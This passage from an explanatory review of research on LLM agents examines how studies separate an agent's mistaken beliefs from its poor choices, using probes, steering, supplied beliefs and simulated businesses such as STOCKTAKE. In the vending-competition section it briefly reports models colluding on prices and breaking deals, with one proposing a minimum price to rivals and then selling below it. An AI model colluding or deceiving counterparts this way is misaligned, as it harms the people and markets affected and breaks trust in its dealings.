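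This objection doesn't apply to the models' stated beliefs, since a model that states an estimate was able to form one. Acting on those beliefs would also have raised payoffs. The gap is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best response to its stated belief did better than its actual play in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

### A grid world and a formula for regret

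Okcu and colleagues try to measure more directly how beliefs lead to actions, by estimating the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. They gave gpt-oss 20B a 9 by 9 text grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal cell. Moving one cell at a time, the model had to collect the key, pass through the door and reach the goal cell. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, with 3,194 decisions in total. For each decision, they also made the model choose without reasoning, to compare its choices before and after reasoning.

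Probes estimated the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The position probe was a small neural network, and the others were linear. To estimate the model's preferences, the experimenters used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that make an agent's observed actions most likely. Here, each state of the grid has a value, and the model should usually move to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

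With a belief and a set of values, they can calculate three quantities, all averaged over the decoded belief:

- **Expected regret:** the value of the best move in each possible state, minus the value of the move the agent made.
- **Belief–action gap:** the value of the best single move for someone unsure of the state, minus the value of the move the agent made.
- **Value of perfect information:** the value of the best move in each possible state, minus the value of the best single move.

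The expected regret always equals the gap plus the value of perfect information. In a constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95, and an agent that knew its position could have expected 5.34. The gap is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, the value of perfect information is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39, and the expected regret is 5.34 − 2.47 = 2.87.

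The formula calculates everything from the agent's own belief, so it has no term for inference loss and can get the value of information wrong. The factory agent that believes 0.35 after an alarm would value perfect information at $21, when it is worth $14.70.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
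|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning appeared to make the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs while making the model less certain of its location. Okcu and colleagues conclude that consistency can improve without a more certain estimate of the state.

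### Whose uncertainty the grid world measured

The model could see the whole grid, including its own position, and the prompt stated whether it held the key. The exact posterior therefore puts 100% on the true state, so the true value of perfect information is zero. Any positive value in the table must come from the model misreading the grid or from the probe decoding the model's beliefs incorrectly.

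In states it had not trained on, the probe identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% expected from guessing. The probe itself is a likely cause of the drop, because it would be strange for a model to lose track of its position by reasoning about a map it can still see. When the experimenters asked the model which neighbouring cells were walls in 15 states, it was right every time, while probes reading its activations were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The probes read only the last three tokens before the model acts. After reasoning, those tokens may mostly represent the chosen move, with the position represented in earlier text that the model can still use.

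A blurred probe would also distort the gap. Suppose a factory agent knows that the machine is faulty and runs it anyway. Stopping would have saved $60, so the gap is $60 and perfect information is worth nothing. If a blurred probe reads the agent's belief as 50%, the gap falls to $10 and the value of information rises to $20, though the agent hasn't changed. The table shows the same pattern of a smaller gap and a larger value of information.

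Okcu and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 2,465 decisions in which every probe's most probable answer was correct both before and after reasoning. The gap still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. But a probe can rank the correct answer first and still spread the rest of its probability widely, and in these decisions the spread increased considerably after reasoning. A better check would replace the decoded belief with the true state, which is known. The value of information would then be zero, and any fall in regret would come from the model's choices.

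The values are also doubtful, because the experimenters fitted them to the model's own moves and then used them to judge those moves. An agent that reliably walked away from the goal would appear to value being far from it, and its gap would be small. The fit also assumes the model knows its true position, so if the model misread the grid, the resulting moves would distort the estimated values.

The fitted values also predicted the model's behaviour poorly. In states left out of the fit, they predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The experimenters fitted a separate set of values for each condition, so the gaps of 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after may not be in the same units. The gap's share of the regret does not depend on the units, and it fell from 69% to 46%, but a less precise probe would also lower that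 share.

Some evidence from the same experiment doesn't depend on the position probe or the fitted values. In three decisions where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The experimenters also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to check which move it currently preferred and whether it could answer six questions about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. So most changes in the preferred move did not come from correcting a mistake about those six facts. They could still have come from working out the route, which is the hard part when the agent can see the maze.

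### Information present and information used

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance. To find out what information a model uses, experimenters have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

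Steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, can test whether the beliefs that probes read affect the model's choices. Sobotka and colleagues used their probes' weights to push a model towards believing, for example, that its opponent held a higher card. They then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it makes when the opponent does hold a higher card. In the simplest game, the choices moved closer in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%, so steering had no reliable effect.

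Llama played best in the version of the game where its decoded belief about the opponent's type was least accurate. The prompt in that version gave each type's payoffs but not its strategy, and Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It presumably found a good action, perhaps from the opponent's past choices, without first working out the type.

In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that matched the prompt 13% to 17%. Changing the model's activations had much less effect. Steering towards a particular move produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Transplanting all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning, at the most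 effective layer, produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

These results are weak evidence about beliefs. The experimenters edited activations to change the choice of move and did not try to change the decoded position, so the edits could not show whether the model used that position. Transplanted reasoning may describe a different position, so a model that follows it could be acting consistently on a new belief.

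In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the activations that encode a model's belief also changes its predictions. They generated sequences of symbols from a hidden state that changed over time, calculated the exact posterior over that state at each step, and trained probes to recover it from the activations. Then they copied activations from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the prediction of the next symbol changed to match the copied belief. In Qwen3 1.7B it generally did, but not when they copied from the earliest layers, even where the probe was already accurate. In OLMo 2 1B, a probe recovered the posterior well, but copying never produced the right change, even when they replaced all the activations for a token.

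*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates a belief from its use. In its experiments, a model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden. After each recommendation, the model is told which flight the user wanted. The experimenters compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian calculation and the other on the users' true choices.

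Researchers trained probes to predict the exact posterior from the models' activations, then gave the decoded beliefs to a program that always picks the flight with the highest expected utility. They also injected new beliefs about the user into each model and measured how often its recommendation correctly changed or stayed the same. A model unaffected by the injection would score about 50%.

| | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on users' true choices |
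|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendation matches the Bayesian one | 84% | 69% |
| Program using the model's decoded belief matches it | 86% | 78% |
| Correct response to an injected belief | 77% | 52% |

The model with Bayesian training falls 16 points short of the exact calculation. Choosing perfectly from its decoded beliefs would recover only 2 of those points, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the beliefs or from the probe's reading of them. The other model falls 31 points short, and choosing perfectly from its decoded beliefs would recover 9.

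Those 9 points may not be choice loss, because the decoded belief may not be the one behind this model's recommendations. In the injection test, the model hardly responded to beliefs built from its own activations. When the experimenters injected beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model instead, this model's score rose from 52% to 61%, so it could make some use of a belief in a clearer form.

The injections also give a reason to interpret failed steering cautiously. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to edit eight layers across about 30 tokens to change the recommendations, and editing a single layer at a single token had no effect. Sobotka and colleagues steered at one layer, so their weak results could mean that the models made little use of their beliefs, or that the edit changed only part of what the models used.

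## Experiments that give the agent the missing knowledge

Measuring an agent's belief, whether from its answers or its activations, can go wrong in many ways. Experimenters can avoid this measurement by giving the agent the knowledge it may have lacked, keeping everything else the same, and seeing which failures remain.

### What each kind of knowledge should remove

The factory agent believes the chance of a fault is 0.35 after an alarm, so it runs the machine. Experimenters could give it rules, the correct probability or the machine's hidden state.

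| What the agent receives | Example | Loss this should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | How often machines are faulty and how often the alarm is wrong | The part of the inference loss that comes from not knowing the world's statistics |
| Correct belief | "The chance of a fault is 63%" | All inference loss |
| Hidden state | "The machine is faulty" | All inference loss and the value of missing information |

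With the correct belief, this agent should stop the machine and avoid its inference loss of $23.2. Knowing the machine's state should save it a further $14.7, which is the value of the missing information. Giving the agent only the rules tests its calculation. An agent that had wrongly assumed faults were rare would now reach 0.63 and stop the machine, while one that already knew the rates but combined them incorrectly would still run it.

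The savings match the terms of the loss only if the agent makes good use of what it receives. Suppose another agent already believes the probability of a fault is 0.63 but runs the machine unless it is certain of a fault. Telling it whether there is a fault saves $37.9, of which only $14.7 is the value of missing information. The other $23.2 is choice loss, because the agent should have stopped the machine at 63%. Experimenters who know the world's odds should calculate the value of missing information directly rather than infer it from how much the agent improves.

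### Rules that the agent could not have guessed

In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on fifteen professional tasks, such as costing a product from its parts or auditing airline bookings. Each task came with a short document of private conventions, reference tables and sometimes code for difficult calculations. In the costing task, a 12% overhead compounds at each level of assembly, a missing price counts as zero, and a part that contains itself counts as −1. A competent agent without the document could produce a sensible costing, but it would not match the answer key.

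The agent received the same instructions with and without the document. They mentioned only an "established in-house specification" and told the agent to apply common conventions if it found none, so that an agent without the document would still submit an answer. To check for leaks, the experimenters searched the instructions and data for the private values and for any mention of the document. They had automatic checks for nine of the fifteen tasks. Such a search can miss a paraphrased hint.

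Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times in each condition. It passed none of the 75 attempts without the document and 51 of 75 (68.0%) with it. With the document, it passed all five attempts on eight tasks and failed all five on three.

The 0% mostly follows from the design, since nobody can guess a private convention. The failures that remained with the document are more informative about competence, but they could come from not finding the document, misunderstanding it or applying it badly. A second agent, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the document and failed all ten attempts at two of the tasks. Tian and colleagues also tested it on those two tasks by putting the conventions and data directly into a conversation, with no files or tools. Qwen recited every convention and got the right answer in all 20 conversations. It could understand and apply the rules, so its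 earlier failures more likely came from handling files, using tools or formatting the output.

For the costing task, the experimenters also wrote a plausible but wrong document that changed three conventions, including the overhead, which it gave as 15%. Opus passed all five attempts with the correct document and none of five with the wrong one, so an official-looking document was not enough. But a pass required every value to be right, so an agent that followed the wrong document would fail even if the document helped it with the rest of the job. Grading the parts that don't depend on the changed conventions would show whether it helped.

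Tian and colleagues kept seven of the fifteen tasks. To qualify, a task needed a pass rate of at least 60% for Opus with the document, 0% for Opus without it, and at most 40% for Qwen with it. Each condition had five attempts, so one attempt changes a pass rate by 20 points, and one of the seven tasks was exactly at both the 60% and 40% limits. The clean results on these seven tasks are also not independent evidence that the method works, because Tian and colleagues used those results to choose the tasks.

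### Supplying a correct belief

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to correct beliefs in three text-based games. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks that involve finding objects in drawers, cupboards and other places. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary science experiments in a ten-room house. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and sees only the cells in its field of view.

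For each game, the experimenters wrote a program that tracks where objects could be. In ALFWorld, an object is equally likely to start in any of the places the game allows for it. When the agent searches a place without finding the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. The agent can ask where an object is and receives the possible places, ranked by probability.

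The experimenters tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two ways of prompting. Combining the beliefs with a checker for invalid actions raised scores and saved steps in every case. Sonnet already scored near the maximum in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where it saved only a few steps, but in BabyAI the beliefs substantially improved its score and speed.

Two controls help to explain the gains. One replaced the beliefs with a memory of only what the agent had already seen. This helped in some cases, but less than the beliefs did, so the gains did not come only from reminding the agent of its past. In the other, Kumar and colleagues made some starting places in ALFWorld much more likely than others, then listed the possible places in random order without probabilities. Agents eventually did about as well with this list, but they took longer. This is expected, because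 with ten possible places and the experimenters' distribution, checking places in order of probability takes 2.9 searches on average, compared with 5.5 in random order.

However, the program also contains facts about the game that the agent doesn't otherwise have. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in a garbage can. Without the program's beliefs, it used up its moves searching the fridge, shelves, drawers and stove burners, including places where the game never puts eggs. With them, it had a list of possible places and eventually found the egg. Sonnet had mainly lacked knowledge of where the game can put eggs, so this success is weak evidence that it had been reasoning badly from what it saw. Giving an agent the starting probabilities and letting it update them itself would separate the benefit of knowing the rules from the benefit of correct inference.

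### Hiding the history

Chattopadhayay and Halder go further with their Belief-State Engine, a program outside the LLM that calculates the exact posterior. At each step, the LLM receives the posterior but not the history of actions and observations. In the Tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the left, then the right, then the left again justifies the same 85% belief that it is on the left as hearing it there once. The agent should therefore act the same way after both histories, but an LLM that reads the full history might not.

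Their consistency test uses pairs of histories with the same posterior. The agent chooses several times after each history, and the score measures the difference in how often it takes each action. The score is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 0.69 if the agent never takes the same action after both histories. They planned to test 200 pairs in each environment, but found none in Tiger and 24 in a simulated attack on a network of six computers, where the agent chose five times after each history.

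An agent that kept its own belief as free text had a median score of 0.043, and in about a quarter of pairs its actions did not overlap. The agent with the exact posterior had a median of 0, which was almost guaranteed because equal posteriors gave it identical prompts. Its upper quartile was still 0.23, which shows how much random variation five choices can produce. The most consistent of the three agents saw only the latest observation and none of the earlier evidence. The test can therefore show that irrelevant details of the history affect an agent, but passing it is weak evidence of good reasoning.

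The evidence that the posterior improved results is also weak. GPT-4o's success rate with the posterior in Tiger was 95%, but it fell to 84% in a second run of 25 games with the same settings. In the network task, the agent with the exact posterior averaged a return of −2.8 and the agent with a free-text belief averaged 7.9, but the uncertainty in both figures was too large to rank them. The design also adds the posterior and removes the history at the same time. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned a version that shows both, which would separate the two effects, but did not run it.

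### Supplying the belief, then the hidden state

In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supply a correct belief and the hidden state in separate runs of the same price negotiations. An LLM bargains with a simulated buyer or seller whose limit price, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden. It plays without help, with the exact posterior each round, or with the true values. The experimenters then divide the gap between the unaided LLM and a calculated reference policy:

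- **Inference:** the gain from receiving the posterior.
- **Uncertainty:** the further gain from receiving the true values.
- **Control:** the gap that remains between the LLM with the true values and the reference policy.

| Share of the gap | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
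| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini has trouble acting even on full information, while the stronger models are limited mainly by decisions under uncertainty. The conclusion about GPT-4o-mini seems sound, since giving it the true values barely helped. Giving it the posterior made its results slightly worse, which could happen if two of its errors had offset each other and the posterior corrected only one.

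The conclusion about the stronger models is less secure. The reference policy reads the other side's tone and posture perfectly, but it does not receive the hidden values. An LLM that receives those values has more information than the reference, so it can match or beat the reference while still bargaining imperfectly. A control share of zero or less is therefore not evidence that a model makes good choices. A reference that also received the hidden values would give a fairer measure.

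A small gain from giving the LLM the posterior is also ambiguous. The LLM may already have inferred the hidden values well, or it may be unable to use probabilities, like the factory agent that stops the machine only when it is certain of a fault. The second explanation seems more likely for at least some of these models, because their stated beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds of bargaining.

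### What an improvement proves

Supplied text can change what an agent does even when it contains no useful information. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked LLMs to predict things that are close to a coin flip, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. The models could answer, search the web or decline. They answered 24.5% of the time with no data, 37.6% with a panel of real market indicators and 36.8% when every number in the panel was invented. More elaborate panels made the models answer much more often but barely changed their stated probabilities. Three of the twelve models were strongly affected, and four never answered.

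Text can also help by directing attention to something the agent already knows. In Tiger, the exact posterior after one reading is 85%, the same as the reading's accuracy. If an agent that knew this accuracy opened a door after one reading, but kept listening when shown "85%", the number must have helped in some way other than correcting a calculation. The models in BayesBench similarly made better triage judgments when the question included their own best guess about the patient. Sobotka and colleagues relied on the same possibility when they prompted game-playing agents with beliefs decoded from the agents' own activations. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) classifies documents by how they affect an agent, and separates adding missing knowledge from warning about a pitfall.

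One control is an irrelevant document of the same length and format. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) uses instructions for setting up office supplies, within 1% of the real document's length. Comparing the agent's results with each document helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of extra text, although the irrelevant instructions may also change the agent's behaviour.

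A document about the same activity makes a poor control, even if it leaves out the facts in question. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested general advice on news writing that contained none of the style rules used for grading. One model produced a wording covered by those rules in 15 of 43 news briefs with this advice, compared with 1 without it.

Another control keeps the document's appearance and changes its content. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026), renaming a document of instructions for logic problems mostly preserved its effect, but replacing the instructions under the same name removed the largest gains, so the content mattered more than the name. This doesn't show that the agent lacked the knowledge, because it may have known the instructions and not thought to use them.

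Experimenters could separate these explanations in the factory by replaying the same alarm with three different messages. One would ask the agent to consider how likely a fault is, one would give the correct 63%, and one a false 30%. If the agent stops the machine after the request alone, it did not need the experimenters' number. If it runs the machine after the request, stops it at 63% and runs it at 30%, it is using the number and probably could not work it out unaided. If it stops the machine after either number but not after the request, the message has probably just made it more cautious.

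Chattopadhayay and Halder ran something close to the false-number test. When they stopped the posterior from updating, so that the LLM always saw 50–50, it listened for 19 of 20 turns on average. Listening is the right choice at 50–50, so the LLM was responding to the value of the probability, not just to being given one. Varying the number further would also test the agent's choices, because an agent that trusts the number and wants to minimise cost should stop the factory machine once the number reaches 40%.

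## Long simulations scored against reference policies

An agent that runs a simulated business for months makes hundreds of decisions, and a mistake in one week may do no harm until several weeks later. Experimenters could give the agent the correct belief at every step, but most let it run the business alone and then judge the final result. The comparison they choose determines what they can learn from that result.

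### Final balances and hindsight

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave LLM agents $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scored them by their final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476. In one failed run, it tried to stock products that it wrongly believed had arrived. In its best run, it kept ordering new products while it still had some in storage, which looks like a bad choice. Neither error can be identified from the final net worth. The only comparison was one person, who played once and finished with $844.

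Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a later version, in which the main score is the bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs, which created it, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a competitive version, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The balances do not show how much of each model's result came from its own decisions and how much from its rivals' behaviour.

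*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scores individual orders as well as results. In one of its five stock-keeping tasks, it compares each of the agent's orders with the order that would have been best given the demand and delivery times that later occurred. This clairvoyant reference uses information the agent didn't have, so it can count a sound order as an error. Suppose a shop sells 20 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and loses $20 for each missed sale but only $1 for each unit left over. It should stock about 27. On a day when customers want exactly 20, an order of 27 is off by 7, while an order of 20 gets a perfect score. Over many days, orders of 20 are also closer to the hindsight answer on average. The measure can therefore reward a pull towards average demand, which *AIM-Bench* treats as a bias in another task.

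In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven LLMs ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The best LLM finished with a net worth of 24,351, less than the 30,000 in cash that each started with, while a hand-written reference policy finished with 131,510. The reference policy has access to each supplier's true quality and each news story's true effect, which the LLMs have to infer, so the gap reflects both their missing information and their mistakes. The LLMs chose the best-quality supplier for 21.5% of order lines, close to the 20% expected from choosing randomly among five suppliers. They may have misjudged quality, or judged it correctly but preferred low prices.

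Even a simple reference policy is easier to interpret if it uses only information the agent can also see. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five newer LLMs with a rule that sets stock levels from recent sales. Each ran 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Four of the LLMs finished below the rule's 210,970 yuan, and hidden information can't explain the difference because the rule had none. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,350 yuan, but beating a simple rule does not show how close it came to the best possible policy.

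GPT-6.1 Sol also had the worst score for pricing. Shi and colleagues estimate that better prices would have earned it about 30 yuan more per machine per day, compared with 1 to 4 yuan for the other LLMs. Over the whole run, that comes to about 109,000 yuan. But the calculation holds the stock in each machine fixed. Each restocking visit costs 35 yuan, so an agent might reasonably charge more to make its stock last until the next one, and this measure would count that as a pricing error.

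### Six hidden processes over 26 weeks

Deb and Krishnan designed STOCKTAKE so that a program could calculate the exact posterior throughout a long task. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer. Each week it reads a report, decides how much to order, from whom and by which route, and writes down its reasons. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes at least three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, but is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

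Six hidden processes affect these costs.

| Hidden process | What can go wrong | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Rises from 20 units a week to 26 or 30, or falls to 14 | Noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Supplier | Ships half an order, ships nothing or fails for good | A scorecard that makes the supplier look one grade better than it is |
| Freight prices | Rise to four times the normal level | A noisy price index and outlook |
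| Port | Congestion or a customs hold blocks arrivals | Waiting times for ships |
| Quality | About 6% of units are defective | A noisy inspection result |
| Canal | Closes, so ships wait or go around Africa | Ship counts, which at first drop equally for a closure and a false alarm |

Before the agent starts, a random seed fixes every change in these processes and every noisy reading for all 26 weeks. The agent's actions affect how much the events cost but not the events themselves, so every policy run on the same seed faces the same congestion in the same weeks.

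The processes are also independent of one another, so a program can track each one separately, which keeps the exact posterior manageable. They have only 24 conditions in all, but those conditions can combine in 3,840 ways, even before counting how long each has lasted.

### The reference, the floor and the skill score

Each week, the information-matched reference updates six exact posteriors from the same report the agent receives. It then samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each and takes the action with the lowest average cost. The list includes three order sizes, two sea routes and measures such as air freight. Because the sampling is random, Deb and Krishnan run the reference 20 times on each seed and average the cost.

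The lower reference policy, or floor, ignores the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring stock on hand and in transit up to about 93 units, always from the same supplier and by the same route. That level allows for average demand during delivery, plus a margin for ordinary variation.

The skill score places the agent's cost between the two:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − reference's cost)

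On one seed, costs were $9,101 for the floor, $6,932 for the reference and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the floor, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so Claude Sonnet 5's skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. An agent scores 0 if its cost matches the floor's and 1 if it matches the reference's, but scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

Deb and Krishnan tested four LLMs on 50 seeds. A smaller LLM read the agents' written reasons and listed which of the six processes the agents described as a current problem. A hidden failure counted as detected once the agent named the right process.

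| Model | Hidden failures detected | Average delay, in weeks | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the floor, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models detected most failures, usually in the week they began, but two of them had higher average costs than a rule that ignores every symptom. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models struggle mainly with choosing actions rather than with estimating the hidden state.

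### One agent that froze and one that overspent

Their example of under-reaction is the Claude Sonnet 5 run that scored 0.26. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24. In week 16, Sonnet noticed the growing delays and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were held up by the congestion it had correctly diagnosed. It was out of stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week.

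The decision in week 22 did not cause the empty shelves in weeks 22 to 24, even though it looks foolish. A sea order placed that week could not have arrived before week 25. Air freight could have arrived sooner, but it saves only $5 a unit ($20 minus $15), so flying in the maximum of 20 units would have saved at most $100 a week. Most of the cost was already unavoidable by week 22, so any serious mistake came earlier.

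Experimenters can find such mistakes by replaying the run from different weeks. *Business Arena* (2026), another business simulation, lets evaluators restore the exact state of a business and continue with a different action, model or reference policy. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), every plan for a simulated bank call centre is tested on the same calls, so researchers can measure each plan's value relative to changing nothing. In STOCKTAKE, experimenters could hand Sonnet's business to the reference policy in week 10, then rerun the simulation with the handover in week 11, and so on. The largest increases in final cost from one handover week to the next would show when Sonnet made its most expensive decisions.

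DeepSeek-V4-Pro over-reacted to a two-week canal closure. It correctly identified the closure, then fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew in units and ordered 80 more by sea, even though it already had 117 units in transit and demand was about 20 a week. The cost of the extra stock remained after the canal reopened. DeepSeek finished with a skill of −1.45, which means its costs exceeded the floor's by 1.45 times the gap between the floor and the reference.

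Both models identified the main problem but may have misjudged how long it would last. A congested port has a 0.85 probability of staying congested each week, up to a maximum of eight weeks, so congestion lasts nearly five weeks on average. Sonnet was not given this figure and was told only that in a congested port "your arrivals are held a week". DeepSeek was told that a canal closure could clear within a couple of weeks or last for many. An agent that expected a long closure would have had good reason to order more, but the list of named problems does not show how long either model expected the disruption to last.

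### Whether stockouts are evidence of bad control

Deb and Krishnan also measure how often an agent runs out of stock in weeks when it has correctly named a current problem. They call this the knowing-doing rate. When port congestion overlapped with a rise in demand, the rate was 34% to 43%, depending on the model.

The models ran out of stock even more rarely in the weeks when they missed the problem, which makes this result weaker evidence that they often see a problem and fail to respond.

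| Model | Stockout rate in diagnosed weeks | Stockout rate in undiagnosed weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |

As Deb and Krishnan note, the likely explanation is that weeks bad enough for an agent to notice are also bad enough to cause stockouts. They therefore do not use the rate to rank the models. A fairer test would compare each agent's stockouts with the reference policy's in the same weeks.

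A stockout is also not always a mistake, because preventing it may cost too much. Nor is it always a mistake for an agent to identify another problem and leave it alone. GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection in 63% of the seeds with serious quality failures, and Deb and Krishnan count this as under-using its options. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units, which is 0.84 units on average in a shipment of 20 with 6% defective. Each recovered unit saves $15 in repairs and at most $20 in unmet demand, so the inspection saves at most about $29. GPT-5.4 was right not to inspect shipments of that size, though inspecting a shipment of 60 or more would usually save more than it costs.

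In 87% of the seeds with a price spike, GPT-5.4 also never fixed its freight price, even though fixing it is free. This is better evidence of a poor choice. The fact that GPT-5.4 had named the spike doesn't strengthen it, because fixing the price locks in the current level and so should be done before prices rise.

### How much inference loss the shortfall can contain

Deb and Krishnan attribute an agent's shortfall against their reference policy to how it acts on its beliefs, not how it forms them. But even when the agent and the reference policy receive the same observations, some of the shortfall can still come from poor inference.

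In the factory example, inference loss alone can make an agent do worse than the floor. The best policy that uses the alarm costs $21.20 a morning, and the floor, which ignores the alarm and always runs the machine, costs $30. Suppose an agent overestimates the danger and puts the chance of a fault at 0.8 after an alarm and 0.45 after a silence. Both are above the 0.4 threshold for stopping, so it stops the machine every morning and pays $40. Its skill is (30 − 40) / (30 − 21.2), or about −1.1. The agent names every fault that sets off the alarm, on the same day, and always takes the best action for its own belief, so its entire shortfall is inference loss.

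A high detection rate with negative skill therefore does not prove that an agent chooses badly. STOCKTAKE's measure of detection easily allows the same kind of error because it ignores false alarms. An agent that named all six processes every week would detect every failure without delay. Grok and DeepSeek had the shortest delays and the lowest skill, as we would expect if they were too quick to see problems.

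Deb and Krishnan have some evidence against this explanation for Sonnet. On the nine seeds where it did worse than the floor, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. However, many would have done so by chance, because about half of all weeks in the test had at least one hidden failure, and seven of the nine seeds came from the group with the most overlapping failures. They did not make the same count for Grok or DeepSeek, the two models for which it matters most.

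Naming the right process is also much less precise than having the right probability. The label "demand" covers both a rise to 30 units a week and a fall to 14, which call for opposite responses. If three processes fail at once, the week counts as correctly diagnosed if the model names any one of them. The detection rate is more lenient than a weekly count, because a single mention at any time after a failure begins is enough. The models named at least one real problem in only 69% to 80% of the weeks that had one.

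Even a small error in a probability can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose a shipment of 20 units is due next week and the shelves will be empty without it, but the port is blocked. Flying in 20 units costs $300. If the port stays blocked, doing nothing costs $400 in unmet demand. Leaving aside storage and later sales, flying in the units is worthwhile if the chance of another blocked week is above 75%. The true chance is usually 85%, so waiting costs $40 more on average. An agent that estimates the chance at 70% will wait, even though it correctly identifies the port problem in its written reasoning.

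That $40 could come from poor reasoning or from missing knowledge, since only the reference has the world's true parameters. Deb and Krishnan could find out how much the missing knowledge matters by giving some agents the same parameters. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) ran this kind of check on a different inventory task by giving GPT-4o the file of true parameters, and describes the result as "the failure of perfect information". GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones might use the parameters better.

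In other ways the comparison favours the agents. They can pay $25 or $30 to learn the true state of the supplier or the canal, which the reference policy never does. The reference is also not the best possible policy, because it is limited to a short list of options and each choice is calculated as if a simple ordering rule will be followed in later weeks. In 33 of 196 runs, the agent scored above 1. Some of those scores may be luck, but an agent could also score above 1 by planning better than the reference or buying information. An agent can therefore make sizeable errors and still fall only slightly short of the reference.

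Each model ran only once per seed, which limits what the scores can show about individual cases. The gap between the top two models and the bottom two is probably too large to be noise, but the order within each pair is less certain. Grok has a higher average skill than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has a higher median and beat the floor on seven more seeds. Averages are sensitive to seeds where the floor and the reference cost nearly the same. Spending $1,000 more than the floor gives a skill of −0.46 on the seed in the worked example, but −2 on a seed where the floor and the reference are $500 apart.

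STOCKTAKE gives good evidence that failure to notice problems does not explain the performance gap between these models. It leaves open whether the stronger models estimate the problems better or choose better responses to them.

### Planning with the agent's own estimates

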